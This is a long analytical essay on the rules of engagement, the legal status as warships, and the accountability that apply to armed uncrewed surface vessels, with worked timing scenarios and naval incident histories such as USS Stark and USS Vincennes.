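Enclosure A never defines "unit". An armed USV might be a unit in its own right, with a commander ashore, or it might be equipment belonging to a crewed ship, like a torpedo.

Permission to defend a USV hardly depends on whether it counts as a unit or as equipment. Shooting at a naval USV on patrol fits the definition of a hostile act because it is a use of force that hinders American forces in their mission. But if the USV is a unit, the rules, read literally, oblige its commander to defend it rather than let an attacker have an empty boat. If it is equipment, the commander can abandon it to avoid a fight. That seems more sensible for a boat that a factory can replace, although no published rule confirms it.

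Baird Maritime's *Unmanned vessels*, an opinion article about the South China Sea, asks whether a warship with no one aboard can claim a right of self-defence, and whether its flag state can invoke self-defence when another state strikes the ship and nobody dies. The American rules answer these questions for the state operating the ship, because they define a hostile act by the use of force rather than by casualties, but they cannot determine what other states will accept.

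The legal scholar Alexander Lott shows why the two questions can have different answers. He writes that a government ship or warship may use force against private attackers, including terrorists in boats full of explosives, but that the victim state cannot invoke its right of self-defence if no foreign state was behind them. An operator could be justified in sinking a terrorist boat that attacks a USV, even if the attack gives the government no right to strike another country.

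The closest precedent in the SROE is the 2005 instruction's enclosure on defending equipment in orbit, which people also control from far away and which usually has nobody aboard. The enclosure lets any commander who controls such equipment protect it passively by moving it, turning it or switching it off. Before using force, commanders must consider how well they can find out what has happened to the equipment, and they should prefer localised, reversible and temporary effects.

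The satellite rules show that the drafters did not think self-defence required a crew, but did think remote equipment needed its own guidance, particularly about uncertainty. The comparison with USVs is limited because disabling a hostile satellite is unlikely to kill anybody, while a USV's gun may be pointing at a boat with people in it.

### Killing people to protect an empty boat

Suppose three men in a speedboat throw a line around a stopped USV and start towing it away without threatening anyone. Towing it off its patrol is arguably force that hinders the mission, which would make it a hostile act under the American rules.

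Proportionality does not clearly prevent the operator from shooting men who are stealing a boat. The published definition compares the force used with the force required to stop the hostile act, without weighing the value of the thing under attack against a human life. If warnings, manoeuvres and shots at the engine have all failed, the text seems to permit lethal fire.

Defenders of that result can point out that a USV may carry missiles, secret software or a sensor that other ships rely on. If a navy announced that it would never kill to protect one, opponents could collect USVs at little risk. But the usual justification for firing early, that sailors may die if the commander waits, does not apply to an uncrewed boat. The operator can accept losing the boat, so it is harder to show that killing was necessary, and a navy could instead design the boat to erase its software or disable its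 weapons.

A separate appendix to the American rules covers wreckage and other government property at sea, which remains American unless the United States explicitly abandons it. Foreign forces commit a hostile act if they use force to disrupt the recovery of "assets vital to national security" or other specified property. An asset is vital only if its theft would seriously jeopardise a national defence mission, and the examples include nuclear weapons and sensitive codes. A missile-armed USV might qualify if the President or the Secretary designated it, but an ordinary small boat probably would not.

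Under the appendix, if foreign forces are already taking American property out of the water, the commander on the scene is to demand that they stop and return whatever they have recovered. The released copy omits some of the steps. This guidance suggests that forces should not immediately fire on someone who takes an unattended object, but it concerns recovery operations and does not clearly apply to a USV on patrol.

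### Who judges hostile intent, and from what sensors

Under the maritime rules, commanders are to judge hostile intent from the available information, including intelligence, political and military factors, and technological capabilities. The rules also state that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case. Software that scores an approaching boat by its speed, course and distance applies such a list, so its score can direct an operator's attention but should not determine whether the boat has hostile intent.

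American forces at any level may decide that an attack is imminent, based on all the facts "known to US forces at the time". On a frigate, the lookout, the radar operator and the captain can pool what they know within seconds. A USV's computer may have registered that a boat is slowing down while the operator ashore is still looking at video from a few seconds earlier. The rules don't specify whether a fact held only in the USV's computer is "known to US forces". An investigator would need an answer after a mistaken shooting, and so would anyone who wanted software to judge whether an attack is imminent.

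A USV typically relies on radar, cameras and a receiver for the identification signals that ships transmit. Its operator can miss things a lookout on deck would notice, such as shouting or a second boat outside the camera's view. If the link is slow, the video may be too coarse to show whether a man is holding a rifle or a fishing rod. But the operator can replay the video, ask a colleague to look, and wait longer than a captain whose own crew is in danger.

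The American rules on air operations list reasons for caution before firing at an unidentified aircraft. For example, it may be in distress, or its crew may be lost or no longer in control. The published part of the maritime rules has no such list, though the classified part may. A small boat can also come too close for innocent reasons, such as a jammed throttle or a skipper who has not noticed that the vessel ahead is armed and uncrewed.

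### Two encounters against the clock

The calculations below are illustrative and do not describe any real engagement or tested system. In both cases an operator ashore supervises one armed USV.

In the first case, the USV's radar detects a boat 4 nautical miles (7.4 km) away, closing at 40 knots, which will arrive in 6 minutes. Suppose it takes 30 seconds for an alert to reach the operator, 45 seconds to examine the video, a minute to call the boat twice by radio and wait for an answer, and another minute to consult a superior. After these steps, which take 3 minutes and 15 seconds, the boat is 3.4 km away and will arrive in 2 minutes and 45 seconds.

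If the USV's machine gun is effective out to 1.8 km, the boat is still about 77 seconds from coming within range. The operator can use that time to turn the USV and see whether the boat follows. If the USV runs directly away at 35 knots, the closing speed drops to 5 knots and the boat needs about 22 minutes to catch it instead of under 3. Retreat is therefore a strong option when the USV is alone, but it leaves the tanker exposed when the USV is escorting a slow one.

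Six minutes is also close to the best case. In a busy strait, a boat 4 miles away may be on an ordinary course and turn towards the USV only when it is 1 mile away, 90 seconds from arriving. The alert and the look at the video would take 75 seconds, leaving 15 to warn the boat, consult anyone or fire.

In the second case, the threat is an anti-ship missile flying 4 metres above the sea at 300 metres a second. The curve of the Earth hides it until it rises above the radar's horizon. The distance at which the radar can first see it is approximately

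d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where d is in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. One term gives the distance from the radar to the horizon and the other the distance from the horizon to the missile. The factor of 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, increased by a third because the atmosphere usually bends radar waves slightly downwards.

With the radar on a 9-metre mast, the distance is 4.12 × (3 + 2) = 20.6 km, and the missile arrives about 69 seconds after it first becomes visible. With a 2.25-metre mast, the distance is 4.12 × (1.5 + 2) = 14.4 km, and the missile arrives after about 48 seconds. A small USV has less warning than a larger one because its radar is closer to the water.

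The operator can use only part of that time to decide. Suppose the software needs 10 seconds to track and classify the incoming missile, and the USV's defensive missile averages 600 metres a second. To hit the incoming missile 3 km away, the USV has to launch when 15 seconds remain. That leaves the operator 44 seconds to decide with the tall mast and 23 with the short one. If the incoming missile flew at 900 metres a second, the short mast would give only 16 seconds of warning in total, and the USV would have to launch before its software had finished classifying the target.

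| Decision | Boat with 6 minutes' warning | Missile with 48 or 69 seconds' warning | After a lost link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check identity | By video, radio or a nearby aircraft | A brief check of the software's label | Software only |
| Warn the other side | Yes | No | A recorded message, if the USV carries one |
| Consult a superior | Yes, if the superior answers quickly | No | No |
| Move away | Yes | Too late to escape | Only as programmed |
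| Approve fire | Yes | Yes, if the alert arrives promptly | Only under authority given beforehand |
| Stop further fire | Yes | Possibly, within seconds | No |

The length of an interruption also matters. A 30-second loss of communications is a minor problem in the six-minute encounter, but in the missile case with the short mast it can use up all 23 seconds the operator has.

Against an incoming missile, a commander decides in advance whether to switch on an automatic mode, and for which directions, speeds and heights. The commander can do this before the link fails, but then has to judge what else might fly through the area. Intent is a smaller problem, because a missile heading for a ship is already a hostile act. The main danger is misidentification, as when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* misidentified an Iranian airliner and shot it down in 1988.

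Gary Roughead, a retired admiral who once headed the US Navy, said in October 2026 that people should decide whether to fire except in immediate self-defence. The two encounters broadly support his view. Six minutes is enough for a person to judge the boat, but with the missile a person may have time only to veto the decision to fire, or no time to act at all.

His exception is narrower than self-defence under the SROE, which covers imminent attacks even when they are not immediate. If a navy let software fire whenever the SROE permitted self-defence, the software could engage threats that a person had several minutes to consider. The exception also needs to specify what the USV is defending. Automatic fire is easiest to justify when a missile is heading for a crewed ship. When it is heading for the USV itself, nobody will die if the weapon does not fire, though the navy may lose a vessel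 that protects others.

### Whether the general rules are enough

The best argument for relying on general rules of engagement (ROE) is that the definitions of hostile act and hostile intent don't require a crew. The United States used armed aerial drones under general ROE for many years, with crews on the ground making the decisions. A person who commands a vessel remotely is still its commander. According to the Lieber Institute's commentary on the *Commander's Handbook*, operators of autonomous weapons must follow the applicable ROE, and an uncrewed surface vessel does not need people aboard to be a warship. A rule written for each new type of vessel could go out of date before a fleet received it, and commanders might assume that it forbade anything it didn't mention.

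This argument works well for a remotely operated gunboat with a reliable link, since the operator can do nearly everything the SROE require of a captain. It works less well as people take less part in the decision. A programmer cannot tell what to write from an instruction to use one's best judgement, or what an isolated machine may do from a right that belongs to a commander. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, an article on a Naval Postgraduate School website, considers the more basic question of whether the United States has defined such systems as ships or vessels.

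The clearest gap in the published rules concerns lost communications links. The maritime part of the Standing Rules of Engagement (SROE) has guidance for defending American citizens and property at sea without contact with higher authority, but it is written for an officer who can still see the threat. When an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) loses its link, the officer may still be in contact with higher authority but unable to see the threat or control the weapon. Directive 3000.09 no longer has a separate clause on lost links.

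The general rules are probably enough to give an operator permission to fire. They do not determine how much of the operator's judgement a navy may hand to software in advance, or what should happen if the operator becomes unavailable. Secret supplemental measures or a concept of operations may settle both questions. If neither does, engineers and programme offices will in effect decide them through the settings they choose.

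### Questions for a USV-specific rule

A rule written for armed USVs would have to answer at least these questions:

- Is the USV a unit in its own right, and if so, which person is its commander at any given moment, including when one operator hands over to another?
- Does the duty of self-defence apply to an empty vessel, or may the commander abandon it to avoid killing people?
- When may an operator use lethal force against people who are seizing or damaging the USV but threatening nobody? Does it matter whether the vessel carries missiles or secret equipment?
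- Which other ships may the USV defend, and how does it recognise them after it loses its link?
- Who may decide that a boat has shown hostile intent, and can a classification by software ever be enough on its own?
- What sensors must be working before the USV may fire, and how old may the information be?
- What warnings must it give, and should it retreat first if it can do so without exposing another ship?
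- Against which threats may an automatic mode fire without approval for each shot? Who may switch it on, and for how long and over what area?
- How many armed USVs may one person supervise at a time?
- How long must the link be down before the lost-link rules apply? Must the USV then hold fire, or may it finish an engagement or defend itself?
- What must happen before it may fire again once the link returns?
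- How does the USV or its operator establish that a threat has ended, and who rescues survivors if the vessel cannot take them aboard?

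## Legal analysis of warship status, command and responsibility

At sea, only warships may exercise belligerent rights, the wartime powers to attack the enemy, stop and search merchant ships, capture them and enforce a blockade. The rule grew out of the Paris Declaration of 1856, which abolished privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to raid enemy trade. If an armed uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is not a warship, its navy needs some other legal basis for letting it fire.

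Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries outward marks of its nationality, has a commissioned officer in command, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". According to the Lieber Institute's commentary on the US Navy's legal handbook, the United States has not joined the treaty but regards most of it as customary law, which binds states through their consistent practice.

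### Article 29 applied to two vessels

Suppose a navy has two armed USVs. Sailors ashore steer the first by video and fire its gun, with a lieutenant in command in the same room. The second patrols for weeks under software that can select targets, while an officer at a headquarters reads its reports twice a day.

Both USVs would probably qualify as ships, which they must do before they can be warships, but the Convention never defines a ship. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, thought the Convention seemed to assume people aboard, since it requires every ship to have a master, officers and a suitable crew. They considered it too early for a firm answer. *From technology to law*, a later article on sea drones, found that none of the definitions in maritime treaties requires anyone aboard. Some national practice supports this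 reading. Global ECCO reported that Britain registered 23 uncrewed craft as vessels in 2021, and that a Canadian court held in 2002 that a submersible did not need a crew aboard to be a vessel.

The ownership and marking requirements are easy to meet, because a navy can put its flag and a hull number on either boat. The status of a leased boat is less certain, since Article 29 does not specify whether the armed forces must own the ship or only control it.

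A lieutenant who controls a boat remotely can be its commander if the law allows command from off the vessel. *From technology to law* found nothing in the ordinary or military meaning of "command" that requires the commander to be aboard, though Schmitt and Goddard thought remote control stretched the meaning of the word. The article concluded that a fully autonomous boat does not meet the command requirement for warship status, because software cannot hold a commission.

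*The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, a restatement of existing law, instead identifies a human officer as the commander. Experts from Australia, Germany, India, Japan, Britain and the United States wrote it, according to Defense One (2023). James Kraska, who was one of them, explained in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) that a vessel operating independently of human decisions may still have a commander and crew ashore or on another ship. That seems the better reading, since no navy is likely to list the software as the commander. But it leaves open how little an officer can do and still be in command. The officer who reads two reports a day, for example, could not intervene in an attack that began and ended between reports.

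The crew requirement is the hardest to meet. Schmitt and Goddard concluded that on a plain reading an unmanned craft cannot satisfy it. *From technology to law* reaches the same conclusion, but would count a USV as a warship if it carried even a few sailors to work the guns. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, another of the Newport Manual's authors, disagrees in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. He argues that the drafters wanted military discipline because privateers had often hired criminals, and that Article 29 should be read in light of that purpose.

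The wording of the crew requirement favours the sceptics, since nobody could man a ship from ashore when states first adopted it in 1907. The argument from the requirement's purpose is still good for a boat controlled from ashore by sailors who are under military discipline and do the work of a crew. It is weaker for a boat whose software does most of that work.

Civilians do not count as a disciplined crew on either reading, and having them aboard can weaken a vessel's claim to warship status. Ranger and Mariner, two US Navy prototypes, crossed the Pacific in 2023 with civilian mariners aboard who were under orders to observe and not interfere unless absolutely necessary. Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024) warned in *The Warship's Remote Operator*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, that a civilian master aboard could turn such a vessel into an auxiliary, a military support ship that may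 carry fuel or supplies but may not attack. News reports also described a red button that stops the vessel and returns manual control to the person aboard. If a civilian can press it, it is harder to argue that the naval officer ashore is in full command.

### Four rival answers

The US Navy's handbook takes the broadest view, stating that warships "may be remotely commanded, crewed, and operated". A USV can therefore be a warship if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew operates it remotely. The Chief of Naval Operations decides which craft receive that status. The Newport Manual also accepts remote command and crewing, as do Cheema and Sarandinaki, two Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, who argue that warship status makes a state responsible for its vessel's actions.

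Other states have not clearly accepted the American position. Heintschel von Heinegg reported considerable opposition to it among the experts updating the San Remo Manual. Australia's classification manual puts remote and autonomous craft under "naval vessels", a wider category than warships. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, published by the Beijing-based institute SCSPI, called the American position an egregious attempt to make international law alone. One navy's handbook is evidence of how that navy interprets the law, but customary law requires much wider agreement.

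Schmitt and Goddard offer a second answer, which avoids the dispute over Article 29. A warship may launch a USV just as it launches a helicopter or a boarding boat, and the warship is then the vessel exercising the belligerent right. This argument works only while the warship actually controls the USV, so it fits a small boat working near a frigate much better than one that left a pier two weeks earlier.

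A third possibility is that the vessel is a government ship without warship status. This makes little difference in peacetime, because the Convention lets any clearly marked and authorised government ship seize pirates or pursue a fleeing vessel, and gives such ships much the same immunity as warships. It matters in war, because a government ship that isn't a warship has no belligerent rights of its own.

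*From technology to law* supports the fourth answer, that an armed USV with nobody aboard is a weapon, like a mine or torpedo. The Newport Manual applies this view only to expendable craft packed with explosives, such as those Russia and Ukraine have used. Ukraine usually calls its boats naval drones or weapons, and *From technology to law* reports no public evidence that it had registered them as ships.

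The paper objects that Article 29 does not mention whether a craft is expendable. The criticism is fair, but the manual's distinction makes some practical sense, since a boat designed to blow itself up has little use for the right to search cargo ships. The distinction is harder to apply to the Corsair, which has both carried explosives into a port and rescued aviators from the water, so the same hull might count as a vessel or a weapon depending on its mission.

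| Status | Main supporters | May it attack in war? | May it visit and capture? | Passage through foreign territorial seas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warship with a remote crew | US Navy handbook, Newport Manual, Cheema and Sarandinaki | Yes | Yes, but boarding needs people | Innocent passage |
| Extension of a warship | Schmitt and Goddard | Yes, under the warship's authority | It may assist the warship | No separate right |
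| Government ship | Schmitt and Goddard, if it is a ship at all | No right of its own | No | Innocent passage |
| Weapon | *From technology to law*; Newport Manual for expendable craft | Yes, as a means its state uses | No | None |

Innocent passage is the right to cross another country's territorial sea without threatening it. Ships may not launch military devices during that crossing, so a warship in innocent passage can't launch a USV.

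### What status changes for firing

Although the legal status of USVs is disputed, a navy may use one against a lawful target whether it calls the vessel a warship, an extension of one or a weapon. In each case, it must follow the same rules on distinguishing military from civilian targets and limiting civilian harm.

The labels can still conflict for one-way boats launched from shore. The Lieber Institute's 2022 commentary, which Raul Pedrozo co-wrote, states that a USV taking part in hostilities must either have warship status or start from a warship. A boat leaving a beach might meet neither condition. Under the Newport Manual, which Pedrozo also co-wrote, the boat would be a weapon and would not have to meet either one. The manual's answer is more convincing, because armies already fire anti-ship missiles from the coast without giving the missile or its truck warship status.

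The choice of label could matter more after a lost link. The 1907 Hague Convention on mines requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control, and torpedoes to become harmless if they miss. *From technology to law* proposes applying both rules to sea drones. States have not adopted the proposal, but it would fill part of the gap in the published firing rules. However, a boat moving at 35 knots could travel 35 nautical miles before it had to disarm, so a rule for USVs would probably also need a distance limit.

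Visit and capture depend on warship status much more than attack does, and they also require people. A USV with warship status could follow a freighter, film its deck and order it to stop, but somebody would still have to read the cargo papers and open containers, and a captured ship may need a crew to bring it into port. In practice, a USV would work alongside a crewed ship or a helicopter with a boarding team, and the crewed ship could then exercise the right of visit and capture itself.

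### Telling a neutral merchant ship from an enemy

The San Remo Manual treats an enemy flag as conclusive evidence that a merchant ship is an enemy vessel, but a neutral flag only as rebuttable evidence that it is neutral. A camera can identify the flag and a receiver can pick up the ship's identification signal, but a crew can falsify either. Ownership and cargo usually appear only in documents.

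An enemy merchant ship is a target only in certain circumstances. Schmitt and Goddard list what can make it one, including carrying troops, gathering intelligence, sailing in a convoy under warship escort, or refusing an order to stop. Small coastal fishing boats and passenger ships carrying only civilians have special protection. The USV may therefore not be allowed to sink a ship even if its software correctly identifies the ship as an enemy tanker.

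When a ship's status is in doubt, a warship can lawfully order it to stop for a search instead of firing on it. If the ship actively resists, it can become a lawful target. An operator could give the order through a USV's radio or loudspeaker. Without a link to an operator, the USV could perhaps play a recording, but it would have to interpret the reply itself, or a silence that might only mean the ship's radio was broken.

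Schmitt and Goddard think autonomous attack can be lawful under narrow settings. They describe USVs that attack only submarines with the acoustic signature of a known enemy class, and others that hold fire when any unidentified ship is within the weapon's destructive radius. Both settings suit open water. Schmitt and Goddard also give examples of unlawful use, such as sending a USV that cannot tell warships from civilian vessels into a port that both use. Conditions in a busy strait are more like those in such a port than those in the open ocean.

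USVs can also help with identification because they can approach a suspicious ship without risking sailors. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and Schmitt and Goddard conclude that a commander with a USV available may be legally required to send it for a closer look if that is practical at the time and would meaningfully improve verification. A navy that buys USVs may therefore find it harder to excuse a mistake made at long range.

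### Surrender and survivors

A ship that has surrendered is no longer a lawful target, provided the surrender is evident to the other side. The United States adds that its forces need to accept a surrender only when doing so is feasible. Schmitt and Goddard infer that a USV's inability to recognise surrender is unlikely to make its use unlawful, although its operators must redirect or recall it if they learn of the surrender and can still do so.

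An operator who sees a white flag on video therefore has to stop, while a boat with a poor camera can continue attacking because nobody saw the flag. If that were the whole law, a navy could reduce its duties by buying worse cameras. The duty to take feasible precautions is the best answer, but it covers what an attacker could have done with the equipment available and may not require better equipment.

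People can surrender to an uncrewed machine if somebody is watching. Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island did so in 1991, when a US Navy reconnaissance drone flew over them. At sea the operator must also decide what happens next, since a USV cannot put guards on a captured ship. The operator could order the crew to stop the engines, move away from the guns and wait on deck for a crewed vessel.

The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to a conflict, after each engagement, to take all possible measures without delay to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. The duty falls on the parties, so the vessel that fired need not carry out the rescue itself. A USV can report the survivors' position, keep its camera on them, drop a life raft if it has one, and guide another ship to them. A small USV might carry two people but not a frigate's crew, and a one-way vessel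 cannot help because it is destroyed in its own attack.

Whether rescue is possible depends partly on earlier planning. If a navy sends a USV to fight a thousand miles from its nearest ship, it may be unable to rescue survivors afterwards. The Convention does not clearly forbid that plan, but a planner who expects to sink crewed ships should at least arrange to alert someone who can help.

In peacetime, a ship's master must help people in distress unless doing so would seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers. Global ECCO reported that the American view is that having no crew does not cancel this duty. British industry guidance requires operators to use their best endeavours to inform rescue services, while some other states argue that an uncrewed ship cannot assist. The exception for danger is narrower for an uncrewed ship because it has no crew or passengers to endanger.

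### Collision rules and the code for autonomous ships

The international collision regulations of 1972 cover every craft capable of transporting people or goods on water. The U.S. Marine Corps copy of the US handbook applies them to any unmanned system that counts as a vessel. One rule requires a proper look-out "by sight and hearing". According to Global ECCO, a remote operator with cameras, radar and microphones could reasonably meet this requirement, but courts have held that relying too heavily on technology is poor seamanship.

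The collision regulations matter for decisions to fire as well as for safety. When two power-driven vessels cross, one must give way and the other must normally hold its course and speed. A boat heading steadily towards a USV may therefore be doing what the rules require. Software that treated a steady closing course as a threat, without working out which vessel should give way, would count compliance as evidence of hostile intent.

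Under a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that still applies to Russia, American ships may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. If a USV counts as a ship, a gun that tracks targets automatically could breach this rule by following a passing Russian frigate.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a separate code for autonomous ships. It describes four degrees of autonomy, from automated aids for a crew on board to full autonomy. A remotely controlled ship with nobody aboard is at the third degree. In April 2023, an IMO working group set out the ideas that a human should always be responsible for a ship and have the means to intervene, but need not be aboard and may be responsible for several ships. The IMO's 2025 timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one in force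 from 2032.

The code is for cargo ships and will not bind warships, but it could still affect the argument over Article 29. If most states accept that a merchant ship's master can work from an office, they will find it harder to insist that a naval commander cannot. The code's requirement for a means to intervene would be difficult to meet with a USV that has lost its link, but a navy could ignore the requirement unless its government adopted it.

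### The seizures of 2016 and 2022

On 15 December 2016, Chinese forces took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. A US government survey ship, USNS *Bowditch*, was operating the glider to collect data such as salinity and water temperature. The Pentagon demanded its return, calling the glider a "sovereign immune vessel of the United States". China said it had picked up an unidentified device to protect shipping, and returned the glider five days later.

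Sovereign immunity means other states may not board, seize or interfere with the glider in peacetime. Schmitt and Goddard identified several possible grounds for it. The glider might be immune as a government ship. Under the German navy's manual, it would share the immunity of the ship controlling it. It might also be immune simply as state property, which is the safest argument because it avoids having to define a vessel.

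Iran tested the same point with surface craft in 2022. On the night of 29 August, a Revolutionary Guards ship began towing an American Saildrone, an unarmed boat with cameras and sensors, in the Persian Gulf. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the boat after about four hours. On 1 September, an Iranian naval ship lifted two more Saildrones from the Red Sea, then returned them the next day after two American destroyers arrived. Iran, like China, described the craft as a hazard to shipping. The US Navy said the boat taken in August was American government property.

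The United States got its craft back in all three cases and nobody fired, though the US Navy said cameras were missing from the two Saildrones taken in the Red Sea. The arrival of crewed ships probably did more to free the Saildrones than any theory of their legal status. The lack of a crew also lowered the stakes for Iran, which would have had to detain sailors if it had seized a crewed patrol boat.

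All these craft were unarmed, so the incidents show only indirectly what would happen to an armed USV. A state that found a missile boat with nobody aboard would have a stronger safety excuse for taking it and more to gain from examining it. In wartime, enemies cannot rely on the immunity argument against each other, and each may attack the other's military USVs or keep them as captured equipment.

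### Who answers for a wrongful shot

Suppose the operator of a remotely operated gunboat mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker and sinks it. The operator may face discipline or prosecution if the video plainly showed men hauling nets. If the video was ambiguous and the mistake was reasonable, there may have been no crime, because war crimes generally require more than an honest error.

The commander is responsible for their orders and for the operator's working conditions. A commander who assigned ten boats to one exhausted sailor might be more at fault than the sailor. Commanders can also be criminally responsible if they knew or should have known about subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. That doctrine doesn't fit autonomous fire well, since software cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision was unlawful, as it would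 be if the commander sent a boat into a crowded port knowing that it could not tell warships from ferries.

Designers are less directly involved in the shot, though an engineer may have chosen the threshold at which the software labelled the fishing boat a threat. Criminal liability is unlikely unless the engineer knew of the danger and concealed it. American courts give military contractors a defence against civil claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A navy that approved the threshold after a proper warning would bear much of the responsibility for it.

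A state is responsible if its navy fires a shot that breaks international law, whichever person made the mistake. Victims need not prove whether the operator or the engineer was to blame, although they may struggle to find a court that will hear a claim against a foreign state. Cheema and Sarandinaki see this state responsibility as a reason to treat USVs as warships. It is a weak reason, because a state is just as responsible for the missiles its navy fires, and missiles are not warships.

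Cheema and Sarandinaki also argue that the remote operator remains responsible however little control she retains. That works as a rule of naval discipline, under which captains routinely answer for groundings that happen while they are asleep, but it goes too far as a rule of criminal law. An operator whose link failed ten minutes before the shot could not have prevented it, and investigators should look instead at whoever decided that the boat could fire without her.

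To resolve these cases, investigators need the video that the operator saw, the software version and settings, the state of the communications link, and the orders in force. A one-way vessel destroys any records aboard that it has not already transmitted, while a gunboat can bring its records back.

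## Incident reports on automatic weapons aboard crewed ships

The US and Japanese navies have investigated several mistaken shots by crewed warships, and one attack in which a warship's automatic gun never fired. These inquiries are the best public evidence of what happens when sailors supervise automatic weapons outside a test range. The weapons are old. Kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 first prompted the US military to automate parts of its air defence, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank.

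### How Phalanx and Aegis fire

Phalanx is a 20 mm gun with its own radar that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. It fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles that come within about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that mile in just over five seconds, which leaves no time for a person to study the target and approve the shot. The gun can therefore operate without human input. Its radar finds an object, its computer checks whether the object is closing fast enough and on a threatening course, and the gun fires while the radar measures how far the rounds miss and corrects the aim.

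In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun finds, tracks and fires on a target unless an operator stops it. In manual mode, it finds and tracks the target, but the operator must fire. In standby, it has power but is not ready to engage. It classifies objects by how they move and does not check whether they are friendly.

Aegis is the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers and on some allied warships. It connects a ship's radars, computers and missile launchers, and it works at far longer range than Phalanx. The crew can choose each target and fire by hand, let the computer propose engagements for an operator to approve, or let the computer engage by itself. The computer responds to each object according to "doctrine statements", conditional instructions that the crew enters and the captain approves. These are machine settings rather than doctrine in the usual military sense. The U.S. Department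 of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ship combat system manuals, describes doctrine in general as something people insert into the system "to adjust and select automated system reactions to threats".

An if-then statement might direct the ship's weapon system to engage any object that is within 15 nautical miles, flying below 100 metres, closing faster than 250 metres a second, coming from the north-east and not identifying itself as friendly. These values are invented, and the real ones are secret. A captain could approve automatic fire in the north-east sector alone and switch the statement off before friendly aircraft return through that sector.

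Before launch, a crew can stop a shot by leaving the statement inactive or by not turning the key that releases the missiles. The system also checks identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the system sends this query before any missile shot and will not fire if it receives the correct reply. After launch, "cease fire" and "hold fire" have different effects in American air defence. Both orders stop further firing, but "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight continue to their targets, while "hold fire" requires destroying them.

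### How a preset turns ROE into machine settings

Under the standing rules of engagement, a commander judges whether a threat of force is imminent, given everything known at the time. Radar cannot measure imminence, so a doctrine statement uses speed, height, direction, distance and the IFF reply instead. These criteria work well for sea-skimming missiles, because almost nothing harmless flies that low and that fast, but they are much less reliable for aircraft, since an airliner and a bomber can have similar speeds and headings.

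Translating the ROE into statements for the weapon also turns a permission into an instruction. The ROE allow a commander to fire, but the commander may decide not to if something about the situation seems wrong. In automatic mode, the weapon fires every time an object meets the conditions. If a government tightens its ROE, a statement the crew has already entered stays the same until somebody edits it.

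Presets let the captain choose the values calmly, with advice, and test them against recordings of earlier traffic. This is better than making the whole judgement in the last 20 seconds, but only if the captain foresaw what would fly through the sector.

### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

An Iraqi F-1 fighter hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq was at war with Iran, and the pilot ostensibly mistook the frigate for an Iranian ship. The United States was not a party to the war.

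The crew had been tracking the jet. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the officer in charge of the combat information centre, from which the crew fights the ship, saw the jet change course at 9:07 p.m. He called for the captain, but nobody could find him. At 9:08 the ship radioed the jet to identify itself, just as the pilot was firing his second missile. The crew then got permission to arm the decoy launchers and put Phalanx in standby. At 9:09 the ship's fire-control radar locked on to the jet. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to the officer directing the fight. The first missile struck about five seconds after the radar lock, according to an early official account in the Los Angeles Times (1987).

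The Stark's Phalanx gun did not fire because nobody had switched it to automatic. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reported that the captain, Glenn Brindel, said he normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at non-hostile low-flying aircraft. That risk was real. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the ship also failed to turn so that the gun could aim at the threat.

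The gun may also have been faulty. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times, in *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, that it should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode. They also said there was no evidence that it would have been unable to fire if the crew had switched it to automatic.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (1987). He blamed serious command deficiencies and found that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The rules in force already allowed a captain to fire on hostile intent. The Navy reprimanded Brindel and his weapons officer, and the United States revised its Gulf rules to press captains to act sooner.

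### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

Less than 14 months later, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the same gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off at 10:17 a.m. from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Nobody answered the ship's radio warnings. At 10:24 Captain Will Rogers III ordered two Standard missiles fired at what he took to be an F-14 fighter. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the aircraft was 9 miles away.

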